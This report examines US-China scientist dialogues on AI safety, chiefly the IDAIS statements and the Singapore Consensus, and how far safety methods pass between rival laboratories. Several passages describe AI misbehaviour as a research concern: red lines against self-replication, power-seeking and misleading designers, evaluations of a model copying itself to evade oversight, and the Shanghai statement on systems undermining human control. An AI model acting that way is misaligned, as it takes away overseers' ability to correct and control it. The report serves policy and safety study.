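# Scientist-to-scientist dialogues on AI safety between the United States and China

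## What the dialogues are and how to tell whether a method has crossed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are closed meetings where senior AI scientists from China and the West discuss the technology's most serious dangers. Each meeting ends in a signed statement. The series began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and reached its fifth meeting in London in April 2026. A second forum, the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, met in Singapore in 2025 and 2026 and produced the Singapore Consensus, a report on which safety research should come first. All four IDAIS founders sit on the steering committee for the 2026 report.

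The United States and China make the world's most powerful AI models and compete hard over them, so dialogue between their safety researchers could matter in two ways. It could carry working techniques from one country's laboratories to the other's, or it could mainly signal to others that leading scientists on both sides worry about the same things. Telling these apart requires careful definitions and a way to measure how far a technique has travelled.

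### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks between states by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments. For example, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters on 20 September 2026 that an official US–China dialogue on AI now existed, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Track II talks are unofficial meetings of experts from different states. Track 1.5 talks mix the two, with officials taking part in a private capacity.

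Track II participants can have links to their governments, as long as everyone understands that they speak for themselves. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expect Chinese participants to have closer government links, on average, than American ones, and say this may limit what the Chinese side can say.

IDAIS is mainly a Track II dialogue, with some Track 1.5 elements. In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists agreed on their text and then took it to senior Chinese officials and company executives, and an official of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority signed the Venice statement. The Singapore exchange is closer to Track 1.5. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists contributors from the British, Japanese and South Korean government institutes for AI safety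 and security, the EU's AI Office and India's electronics ministry, all of whom took part as individuals. It lists no one from a US government agency.

The main reason to meet unofficially is that official talks break down easily. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, recalls that China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. During the spy-balloon incident of 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Unofficial talks can continue through such periods. In September 2026, Olcott, Leahy and colleagues reported in *لماذا تختلف أمريكا والصين حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* that Chinese think tanks and technology companies had been talking informally with American counterparts, although no official AI talks had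 followed the dialogue that China announced in May.

Scientists also have technical problems to discuss, which diplomats often lack. Guest and colleagues point out that these problems tend to have clearer right answers, which people can look for together, while political disagreements remain unresolved. They add that a public statement afterwards may prevent a situation in which each country skips precautions because it assumes the other will. But participants face real risks. Critics at home may accuse a scientist of consorting with an adversary, and officials may see the meeting as an attempt to make foreign policy without permission.

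Kimmel reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, counts 12 unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West. A technique that passed between researchers in a closed meeting could therefore have done so outside IDAIS.

### Who runs the meetings and what happens at them

Four scientists convened the first dialogue. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

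FAR.AI, a US non-profit research group, organised and facilitated the first meeting together with Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the Ditchley Foundation (FAR.AI Staff, 2023, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped to develop that meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), which has run the series since. SAIF began as a project under FAR.AI's legal and financial umbrella. It left in the latter half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a page on FAR.AI's website. FAR.AI announced the completed move on 1 May 2025 in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The two remain close, and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on SAIF's board in a personal capacity.

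SAIF's money comes at least partly from private American foundations. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records two grants totaling $1,167,513 for SAIF's general work on AI policy. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records grants for the dialogues themselves, of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. SAIF says it takes no funding from corporate AI laboratories. Funding sources can affect the credibility of a forum like this one. Guest and colleagues cite the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms. The conferences seem to have lost credibility in the United States because much of their funding came from Cyrus Eaton, whom critics saw as soft on communism.

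Singapore's government organises the exchange held there. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority shared the secretariat for the 2026 exchange with Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology.

| Date | Place | Hosts | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | FAR.AI, CHAI, Ditchley Foundation | A shared understanding of extreme risks from AI |
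| 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing | SAIF, then part of FAR.AI | Red lines: things an AI system should never be allowed to do |
| 5–8 September 2024 | Venice | SAIF, Berggruen Institute | Enforcing the red lines; preparing for emergencies |
| 26 April 2025 | Singapore | Singapore | Priorities for safety research |
| 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | SAIF, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems and loss of human control |
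| 17–19 April 2026 | London | SAIF, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyber and biological attacks that use AI |
| 18–19 May 2026 | Singapore | Singapore, with Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute | Updated research priorities; managing the risks of AI agents |

Sources get some of these details wrong or disagree about them. Some press accounts wrongly place the first meeting at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI Safety Summit shortly afterwards. FAR.AI's list of events dates the meeting to 31 October, but that is the date of CHAI's press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), in which the organisers wrote that they had met "earlier this month". For Venice, FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), gives 6–8 September, while its list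 of events and Portside's *Sunday Science*, a reprint of a New York Times report, give 5–8 September. The London dates and venue, the Royal Society, come from Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). None of the seven meetings took place in the United States.

A dialogue lasts two to four days, and participants attend by invitation. In Beijing, they spent the first day discussing technical and governance questions and sharing their research agendas, and ended it with a statement. In Venice, the scientists wrote their statement in the first half of the event and then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state. The London group drafted and signed its statement within three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The public sees the statement and the names of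 its signatories. The Ditchley Park statement had 19 signatories, four of them from Chinese institutions. Most were professors, several of whom also ran institutes, and one was a doctoral student.

What participants say in the sessions is harder to know. Guest and colleagues offer some idea of the thinking behind such meetings, since one of them, Fynn Heide, later co-founded SAIF. Their advice is general, though, and IDAIS may not follow all of it. They recommend a Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. They also want technical sessions, for example on research findings about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend.

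But Guest and colleagues also warn that a frank technical discussion could help a rival build stronger systems, because knowledge about making AI safe is so entangled with knowledge about making it powerful. They suggest that organisers could set guidelines against sharing technical specifics and steer the discussion towards concepts. That is sensible advice, but a technique consists mostly of its specifics, so a dialogue that followed the advice strictly could produce a good deal of agreement and hardly anything an engineer could use. Guest and colleagues do not promise usable techniques. The two benefits they hope for are greater concern and understanding, and a step towards deeper cooperation.

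### What counts as a method

A safety method is a technique, test or procedure that makes an AI system safer or shows how safe it is, described well enough for someone else to use. One example is a list of 500 dangerous requests, with instructions for putting them to a chatbot and a rule for scoring the answers. This kind of method is called an evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A statement such as "Chatbots should not help people to build weapons" is a goal rather than a method, even if many people sign it.

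Some of what a tester knows about such a list is codified knowledge, which a stranger can use from the written material alone. It includes the requests, the code that sends them and the scoring rule. The rest is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people usually learn by working with someone or watching them. When a model fails a hacking task, for example, an experienced tester may suspect that the instructions were clumsy and the model could do the task, and will have a hunch about what to change before trying again. That hunch isn't recorded in the file, and two deans are unlikely to pass it on over dinner, which is one reason to care about who attends.

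Readers also need to distinguish coordination from collaboration, because joint statements use the language of both. Suppose a company in California and another in Shanghai agree to test every new chatbot for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and each writes its own test. They have coordinated by agreeing on a goal and pursuing it separately, which can work very well even if they share no methods. If engineers from the two companies instead write one test together and run it on both companies' chatbots, they have collaborated.

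### Five steps of transfer

The following scale, from agreement to joint work, is this report's own rather than an established measure, and others could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere.

1. Shared concern: people on both sides name the same danger. A statement that scientists from both countries have signed is enough to show it.
2. Shared research agenda: both sides name the same problems as the ones to work on. The evidence would be a joint list, specific enough for a funder to choose projects from it.
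3. A method explained to the other side. This takes a programme, a set of slides or a first-hand account that shows who presented which method to whom. A session title such as "evaluations" would not do.
4. A method used by the other side. Here one would look for a paper, a safety report on a model or a piece of code from the other country in which researchers run the method, and either credit it or reproduce details that identify it.
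5. Joint work: named people from both countries build or test something together. A joint paper or dataset shows this if its authors really did share the work. A long list of contributors at the front of a report is weaker evidence, since some of them may only have sent comments.

The steps rank how much has passed between the two sides, but real cases can skip some of them. For example, a Chinese engineer can download and run an American test (step 4) without having heard anyone explain it (step 3) or being worried about AI escaping human control (step 1).

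A signed IDAIS statement reaches step 1 almost by definition, and a joint report on research priorities is a step 2 document. Higher steps require evidence from outside the published texts. In March 2026, Heide led a SAIF delegation to a joint safety seminar at Tsinghua's College of AI. A seminar seems better suited to explaining methods than a drafting session, but Tsinghua University's account mentions only "key AI safety issues" and names no method, so it doesn't show that the seminar reached step 3.

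### Open publication as the rival explanation

The scale measures how far a method has got, but not how it got there. This is the main difficulty with the question, because most safety methods appear in open papers, often with code, and could have crossed that way rather than through the dialogues.

Suppose a group in Berkeley publishes a new test for deceptive behaviour in March. In September the head of the group meets the director of a Shanghai laboratory at a dialogue, and in December that laboratory reports results from the test. The method may have reached China through the meeting, but the dates would be the same if a student in Shanghai had read the paper in March and never spoken to the director about it. Step 4 happens in both cases, but the dialogue contributes to it only in the first.

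Even when a method has been openly published, the meetings may have helped spread it. Not everyone reads a public paper, and a laboratory director who hears a respected colleague praise a test may go home and tell the staff to try it. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which suggests that lack of access is often not the problem. A meeting that persuaded a laboratory to adopt a public method would have been useful but would have left almost no evidence of its influence, and even less where organisers applied the Chatham House rule.

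Crediting a meeting with passing on a method requires evidence that open publication would not also produce. A participant might say on the record where an idea came from, or laboratories that sent someone might take up a method sooner than similar laboratories that did not. The strongest evidence would be a method that its inventors had not yet published when the two sides met, or a later Chinese or American version that contains working details missing from the public paper.

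## Theory: which safety knowledge rivals can share and what a joint statement signals

The clearest sign that the meetings spread methods between the two countries would be one side sharing an unpublished method with the other. But rivals have the most reason to keep unpublished methods to themselves, so it helps to ask which safety knowledge a laboratory could share with a competitor without regretting it.

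*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that no state gains if a rival loses control of a very powerful AI system, so every state has a reason to spread solutions to the alignment problem. The 2026 Singapore Consensus compares AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but share safety information. It uses the term "area of mutual interest" for AI safety knowledge that competitors would gain by sharing.

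A report of a faulty valve doesn't help a competitor build a faster aircraft, but sharing a method for making AI safer can also help a rival make it more powerful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. RLHF can make a chatbot less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes the chatbot better at following the wishes of its owner, which could be an army.

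### Four risks and four areas of research

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses how risky it would be for rivals to work together on different kinds of safety research. Its 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio, who co-founded IDAIS, and Saad Siddiqui and Conor McGurk, who list the Safe AI Forum as an employer. These three have some interest in finding that cooperation can be safe. None of the 22 lists a Chinese institution, so the analysis may miss risks that would worry Beijing more than Washington.

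Rivals have cooperated on sensitive technology because some dangers cross borders, some projects cost too much for one country, and agreed inspections can reduce the fear of a surprise attack. A country with a lead may also give a safety device away, as the United States did with early locks for nuclear weapons. Scientists often cooperate simply because the person who knows most about their problem works abroad.

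Rules for such work already exist. Universities ask researchers to check foreign partners against sanctions lists, consider their military links and consult lists of export-controlled items. But Bucknall and colleagues find that few of these rules deal with the features of a particular technology. For AI safety, they suggest four risks to consider:

- **Advancing the frontier.** Joint safety research may make the world's most capable systems more capable, including in dangerous ways.
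- **Helping the rival more.** Even if both sides learn something, the one that is behind may catch up.
- **Exposing secrets.** To work out how AI-assisted hackers could damage a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may need to know how that infrastructure works.
- **Giving an opening for harm.** A partner could hide a backdoor in shared software or misuse computers that the other side provides.

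They then assess four areas of research for these risks: verification mechanisms, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification mechanisms are technical ways to check a claim about an AI system or its hardware without trusting the party making it. A company might claim, for example, that it trained a model with no more than a certain amount of computing power. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure covers the software and computers that safety researchers use.

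| Area | Advancing the frontier | Helping the rival more | Exposing secrets | Giving an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal: researchers check claims about a system and don't improve it | Minimal: the parties can check only properties that all of them already know | Minimal to moderate: hardware checks may reveal sensitive details | Minimal to moderate: a partner could build in a way to fake compliance |
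| Protocols | Minimal: the parties write down existing knowledge | Minimal: they can keep to what everyone knows | Minimal: they can avoid national-security topics | Minimal: nobody handles the other side's systems, though states may bend standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general-purpose tools also help capability research | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use the tools too, but shared use makes this easier to notice | Moderate: partners may have to describe existing national infrastructure | Moderate: a partner could misuse computers or insert backdoors |
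| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: testing rarely improves a model, but some testing techniques do | Minimal to moderate: a rival may learn those techniques | Moderate: cyber and weapons tests draw on sensitive expertise | Minimal to moderate: a shared question set is fairly harmless, but access to a model is riskier |

Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it checks claims that somebody has already made. An evaluator might try to discover what data a company used to train its model. A verifier would check only whether the company trained the model on a named dataset, which reveals much less. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew observation aircraft over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Verification still carries some risk, since an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also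 see how the owner guards it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest designing verification tools that don't depend on the details of a particular chip. They also suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws, which would make it harder to hide a backdoor.

Protocols are the easiest to share, because the parties only write down what they already know. Bucknall and colleagues think protocols suit governments best when they specify outcomes and leave the actions open. But such a protocol is closer to a shared goal, and isn't a safety method in the sense used here, because it specifies what a laboratory should achieve but not how. Two countries that adopt it have coordinated but not collaborated.

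Evaluations are harder to share because testers want to know the most that a model can do, and the techniques they use to find out can also improve the model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now include that instruction in their models' system prompts. A good test for a dangerous ability also helps anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress. These problems are smaller for other tests, such as those for false or biased content.

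The risk of sharing infrastructure depends largely on what the partners share. General testing software, such as the British government's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, reveals few secrets. A shared cluster of powerful computers is riskier, since somebody could use it to build the dangerous systems it was meant to study.

The ratings are the authors' own judgements, and they give no scoring rule. No rating is worse than "moderate", so the areas differ only within a fairly mild range. More importantly, the authors assess risks and leave the benefits to future research. An area can be low-risk because rivals would share little of value, and the table does not show the difference between such an area and one where they could safely share a great deal.

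This work has at least influenced research agendas. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Venice dialogue as one where Western and Chinese academics proposed cooperating on verification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites work by Bucknall in introducing areas of mutual interest. This is movement at step 2 of the scale, mostly among people who already knew each other.

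### What scientists can discuss without leaking capabilities

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, consider a narrower problem: what can participants put on the agenda without giving away something that their governments would want to protect? (Oliver Guest also co-wrote the guide for organisers discussed earlier.)

Sharing safety knowledge with a rival raises concerns about two kinds of leak. "Proliferation" means spreading knowledge of how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use abilities. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means revealing how capable a country's systems already are, which is easy to do by accident. For example, if a researcher mentions that her company has started testing its models for help with biological weapons, her listeners may conclude that the newest model can provide such help,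 whether or not it can.

Some participants may also deliberately reveal capabilities to build trust. It is unclear whether this would make an AI race more dangerous. Guest and Williams cite one formal model in which more disclosure increases the danger, and a later one in which disclosure increases the danger only if a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of winning.

Much of their list of safer topics concerns policy: how to regulate AI, which red lines to draw, how to stop dangerous systems from spreading to third countries. It also includes three areas of technical research that seem unlikely to make models more useful:

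- Multi-agent safety aims to keep AI systems safe when they interact. Even simple trading programs can fail together, as they did in the "flash crash" of 2010. The problem suits international work because the systems may belong to many different owners.
- Power aversion aims to stop a system from acquiring money or influence that it doesn't need for its task.
- Anomaly detection aims to notice when a system behaves strangely, for example because it has received an input unlike anything in its training data.

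Guest and Williams divide evaluations into two kinds, a useful distinction missing from the table above. Some test for offensive abilities, such as knowing how to make a bioweapon. Others test for evasive abilities, which would help an AI system escape human control, for example by copying itself to another server. Testers often have to strengthen an ability to measure it, so a government would not want to teach a rival how to test for offensive abilities. Tests for evasion are safer to share, because it is hard to see how a rival could turn an AI system's ability to evade *all* human oversight into a weapon. Sharing them still carries some risk, because the techniques that help a model copy itself may also help it do other long tasks without supervision.

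Scientists who discuss only published research leak very little, but Guest and Williams concede that the discussion may be less productive than if participants could describe problems in their unreleased systems.

### Where American and Chinese documents agree

A topic also has to interest both sides. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. In April 2024 they collected government policies, company white papers and papers announcing new models, which they read in the original languages. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

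The researchers read each document line by line and labelled passages by the risk or policy discussed, which gave them 241 Chinese quotations and 189 American ones. Two authors then independently graded the overlap on each topic and settled disagreements by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant partial agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant most of the evidence pointed to differences.

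| Overlap | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and the public together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems that nobody can interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
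| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data and computing power; legal liability; pilot schemes |

The strongest agreement concerns ordinary product safety. On dangerous capabilities, which matter most to IDAIS, both sides used similar words for rather different worries. American documents discussed whether AI would make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. A Chinese state-linked think tank also tested models for knowledge of hazardous chemicals, but it treated this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about AI that copies itself or evades control, but far more in the American documents.

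These results need some caution, partly because the team did not measure how consistently different readers applied the labels. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from the executive branch, and many of those from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. The table therefore reflects early 2024, and its American half is now out of date. Siddiqui and colleagues also warn that agreement on a topic doesn't make it the most valuable one to discuss. For scientists' dialogues such as IDAIS, they recommend discussing how to use AI to make other AI systems safer, for example by automating evaluations, a technical subject on which scientists would have methods to exchange.

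They also noticed that a white paper by the Chinese company Tencent referred to model evaluations done in the United States. Tencent's staff could have learned about them just by reading.

### What a signature tells the other side

Even if scientists share no methods at a meeting, their joint statement might change what people believe about the other side. Whether it does depends on who would have been willing to sign it. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo, summarising the theory, explains that observers learn little from an action that requires no sacrifice, because people with good and bad intentions are equally free to take it. Scholars of international relations call this "cheap talk". A costly signal, by contrast, is one that an insincere person would be unlikely to send.

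Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much this matters. Take an American official who wonders whether Chinese scientists are sincere about AI safety, in the sense that they would change their own laboratories' work because of it. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. She starts with a 40% belief that a given scientist is sincere, and expects a sincere scientist to sign a statement with probability 0.8 and an insincere one with probability 0.5. If the scientist signs, her belief should become:

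(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.32 / 0.62 ≈ 52%

In other words, out of 100 such scientists, 32 sincere ones and 30 insincere ones would sign, so a signature hardly separates them. Now suppose that signing is costly enough that only one insincere scientist in ten would do it:

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.32 / 0.38 ≈ 84%

Sincere scientists behave the same way in both cases. The whole difference comes from how the insincere ones behave.

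IDAIS has now issued five statements, but a scientist's later signatures add much less evidence than the first. Someone who signed the first statement to please a colleague or to travel would probably sign the next one for the same reason. If the official treated five easily given signatures from one scientist as independent evidence, her belief would climb from 40% to about 87%, which is more than they justify.

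CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes several kinds of costly signal. One is "tying hands", where someone makes a public commitment and suffers consequences for breaking it. Another is a "sunk cost", which the sender bears from the start. Signing a safety statement can tie a scientist's hands a little, since a laboratory director who later builds what he called unacceptable will look like a hypocrite. But this works only if the statement is specific enough for others to notice a breach, and a pledge to take risks seriously is too vague for that.

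For a Chinese scientist, the main question in signing a joint statement is whether officials permit it. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, an analysis by a charity that funds such dialogues, assumes that participants from China's party-state attend only with the Communist Party's consent. If so, signing a text that officials are happy with carries very little risk, while going beyond it could be very risky. In Beijing and Shanghai the scientists took their statements to senior officials, which suggests that they did not expect to cause offence. Their signatures may therefore reveal more about what the Chinese government will tolerate than about what the signatories privately believe, though a foreign government might want to know both.

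American scientists don't need permission to attend, but they face suspicion. During the Cold War, a Reagan administration official described figures in the Pugwash Conferences as "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse". The Logan Act of 1799 makes certain unauthorised negotiations with foreign governments a crime. These risks are probably low for a tenured professor who has warned about AI for years. His signature is uninformative both for that reason and because everyone already knew his views. A company executive's signature would be more informative, because slowing down for safety could cost the company money.

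The risk of signing a joint statement changes with politics. An American who signed in 2025, when Vice President Vance was dismissing "hand-wringing about safety", went against the government's mood. By September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary was announcing an official AI dialogue with China. Signing has probably become more comfortable since 2025, which makes it a weaker signal.

Even costly signals may not persuade people as they should in theory. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) reports three controlled experiments on sunk costs. As expected, players with high resolve were more likely to pay these costs, but observers did not back down as the players thought they would. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) reports later experiments in which all four kinds of signal could add credibility when costs were high, but only one, "reducible costs", did when costs were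 low. Because these experiments tested resolve, whereas a safety statement is meant to reassure, the findings may not carry over, but they give no reason to expect much from a low-cost signature.

### How unofficial talks might have effects

Scientists in a dialogue learn more than the public does because they can see who attends, who defers to whom and who looks uncomfortable when a proposal comes up. Founders Pledge describes this in Bayesian terms, with trust affecting both what people believe at the start and how much new information changes their beliefs. Trust can also fall if a participant discovers that the other side is dishonest, which is useful to know too.

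Exchanging information and building trust is the first of seven ways in which, according to Founders Pledge, unofficial talks might have effects. The others are:

- solving particular problems, which saves diplomats the work;
- training experts who can later advise or join governments;
- supporting official talks, for example by testing an idea before a diplomat has to propose it;
- keeping discussions going when a new government loses interest;
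- drawing officials' attention to a danger they have overlooked;
- providing a channel for messages in a crisis.

The analysis rates drawing attention to a danger as the strongest of these. A famous scientist can take an idea almost directly to people in power, in two countries at once, for roughly $100,000 to $300,000 per session. This may work particularly well in a centralised system, where persuading one person at the top can be enough. But officials may come to see the danger as a foreign idea, or the dialogue as an influence operation.

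The crisis channel has reportedly been used at least once. In 2020, some Chinese officials feared that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former US policymaker told Founders Pledge that these officials raised their fear through unofficial dialogues, and that the message reached Pentagon leaders, who then called their Chinese counterparts to reassure them. This is one person's account, but it is more specific than most claims that dialogues build trust.

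Almost all of these routes lead to governments. Problem-solving is the most likely to produce a method, and information exchange could also include sharing good practices. But Founders Pledge says that international scientific conferences and workshops may be better if problem-solving is the only aim, and it recommends against funding dialogues with no connection to policymakers. So a major supporter of these talks does not support them mainly as a way to move techniques between laboratories.

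Dialogue can also lead to new safety research through embarrassment. If one side keeps bringing long research reports and the other brings nothing, the second may start its own research before the next meeting, even if neither has shared any methods. Someone counting Chinese safety papers could easily mistake this for knowledge transfer.

Founders Pledge acknowledges that its account is only partly tested. It cites a study of conflict mediation in which combining official and unofficial talks was about 1.2 times as effective as official talks alone, but treats this as weak evidence because the conflicts that attract unofficial mediators may differ from the rest. Founders Pledge also has a stake in the answer because it recommended grants to FAR.AI when FAR.AI hosted IDAIS.

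### A prediction and its weak points

These arguments suggest that the safest topics to discuss are those where a meeting adds least to the published literature. Protocols are low-risk because they record what everyone knows, and talks about published papers are low-risk because the papers are public. Information that would be new to the other side is more likely to be sensitive.

A meeting could still add something if it supplied trust or tacit knowledge. But the tacit knowledge that would be most useful to share is often also the riskiest, at least in evaluations of dangerous abilities. For example, the experienced tester described earlier knows how to get more out of a model that has failed a hacking task, and Bucknall and colleagues worry about passing that skill to a rival.

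Trust is a better candidate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that rivals need close technical cooperation and considerable trust to share complex nuclear safety technology, but less to share simpler devices. If AI is similar, meetings would matter most for complicated methods and would have to continue for years. A three-day meeting that must also draft a statement leaves little time to build trust.

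The prediction is weakest for verification. A government is unlikely to rely on a device that its rival designed alone, however good the published description. If engineers from both countries build the device together, each side has a reason to trust it that a paper couldn't provide. Joint work is therefore part of the method, and the risks are still fairly low. A dialogue could introduce the people who will build such a device, though a weekend is too short to build one.

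Another problem with the prediction is that much unpublished knowledge is dull rather than sensitive. Laboratories seldom write papers about safety tests that give inconsistent results, or monitoring systems that raise so many false alarms that staff switch them off. A rival could learn from these failures without becoming more dangerous. Guest and Williams similarly suggest that participants share lessons from implementing safety practices, and they allow for sharing unpublished findings about tests for evasive abilities. Such exchanges could safely convey new information, though if a laboratory hears that a test failed and decides not to try it, that decision leaves no record to cite.

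## Documents: the five statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety

The five signed statements are the main public record of the dialogues. None of the 190 sentences in the Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and London statements describes a safety method well enough for a reader to use it, though the statements would be an obvious place to share one with laboratories in both countries. The statements were mostly for governments, and a minister has little use for a testing procedure, so the omission doesn't mean that the scientists tried to pass on methods and failed.

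### What the signatories asked for

The Ditchley statement of October 2023, which CHAI published in English and Chinese, is 22 sentences long. Its signatories wanted governments to register all models above a certain level of ability, including open-source copies, to monitor large data centres and to require independent audits. They also wanted red lines, and a developer whose system crossed one would have to shut down every copy immediately, but they didn't yet say what the lines should be.

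Their most specific request was that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and that governments fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. An outsider could check whether a company had done this, but only after deciding what counts as safety research. RLHF, for example, makes chatbots both safer and more useful, so a company that counted all its work on RLHF could get closer to a third without changing what it spends money on.

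The Beijing group drew the red lines in March 2024. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
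- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross one of the other lines.

The other four red lines depend on the one about deception, because testers can't enforce a limit on an ability that a system hides from them. How much the red lines prohibit depends on the words "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", which the text doesn't define. For example, it doesn't settle whether a chatbot that saves a weapons designer a week of reading has helped substantially. Researchers who have since turned red lines into tests have had to decide such questions themselves.

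The Beijing signatories repeated the request for a third of research budgets. They also proposed denying a country access to global markets unless an international audit found that its AI rules met a global standard.

The signatories' most relevant request for spreading methods was a modest one for visiting-researcher programmes and in-depth conferences and workshops. Someone who spends six months in a foreign laboratory will pick up far more tacit knowledge than a dean can at a three-day dialogue. The signatories seem to have hoped that the dialogues would lead to such exchanges rather than replace them.

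The Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (September 2024), contains a more detailed plan. The signatories wanted national AI safety authorities to prepare for emergencies by meeting in an international body. Through it, the authorities would agree on registering models, reporting incidents and making contingency plans.

The Venice group proposed a "safety assurance framework" to enforce the red lines. Regulators would set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. Developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. Independent auditors would check the developers' claims. After release, automatic checks could shut a model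 down if someone used it outside the conditions it was designed for.

The signatories pointed out that engineers in other dangerous industries already write safety cases. But the statement specifies only what the analysis should achieve. A laboratory writing a safety case for a chatbot would have to work out for itself what to measure and how to turn the results into a probability of disaster.

The group's final proposal was that many governments and philanthropists fund research on verification. Researchers would look for ways to check a developer's test results without exposing private information, and eventually ways to check other states' claims. The signatories mentioned independent audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They wanted international teams to develop these tools and try to break them. This is a request for collaboration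 rather than coordination, in an area where rivals can work together at fairly low risk.

The Venice statement replaced the earlier request for a third of research spending with a request for a "significant fraction" of the world's AI research budget. The news site Futurism found the statement detailed about remedies but rather vague about the dangers.

The Shanghai statement of July 2025 deals at length with one danger, AI systems that undermine their creators' attempts to control them. According to IDAIS, it presents examples and case studies of such systems. The signatories asked that developers be required to evaluate advanced models and monitor them before and after release, that countries agree on red lines an international body could help to verify, and that researchers develop systems that are "safe by design" rather than adding safety measures later.

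Some accounts call this text the "Shanghai Consensus", which is easy to confuse with the Singapore Consensus. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* describes it as the first global call to keep AI systems under human control, but the Ditchley signatories had asked for "sufficient human control" almost two years earlier.

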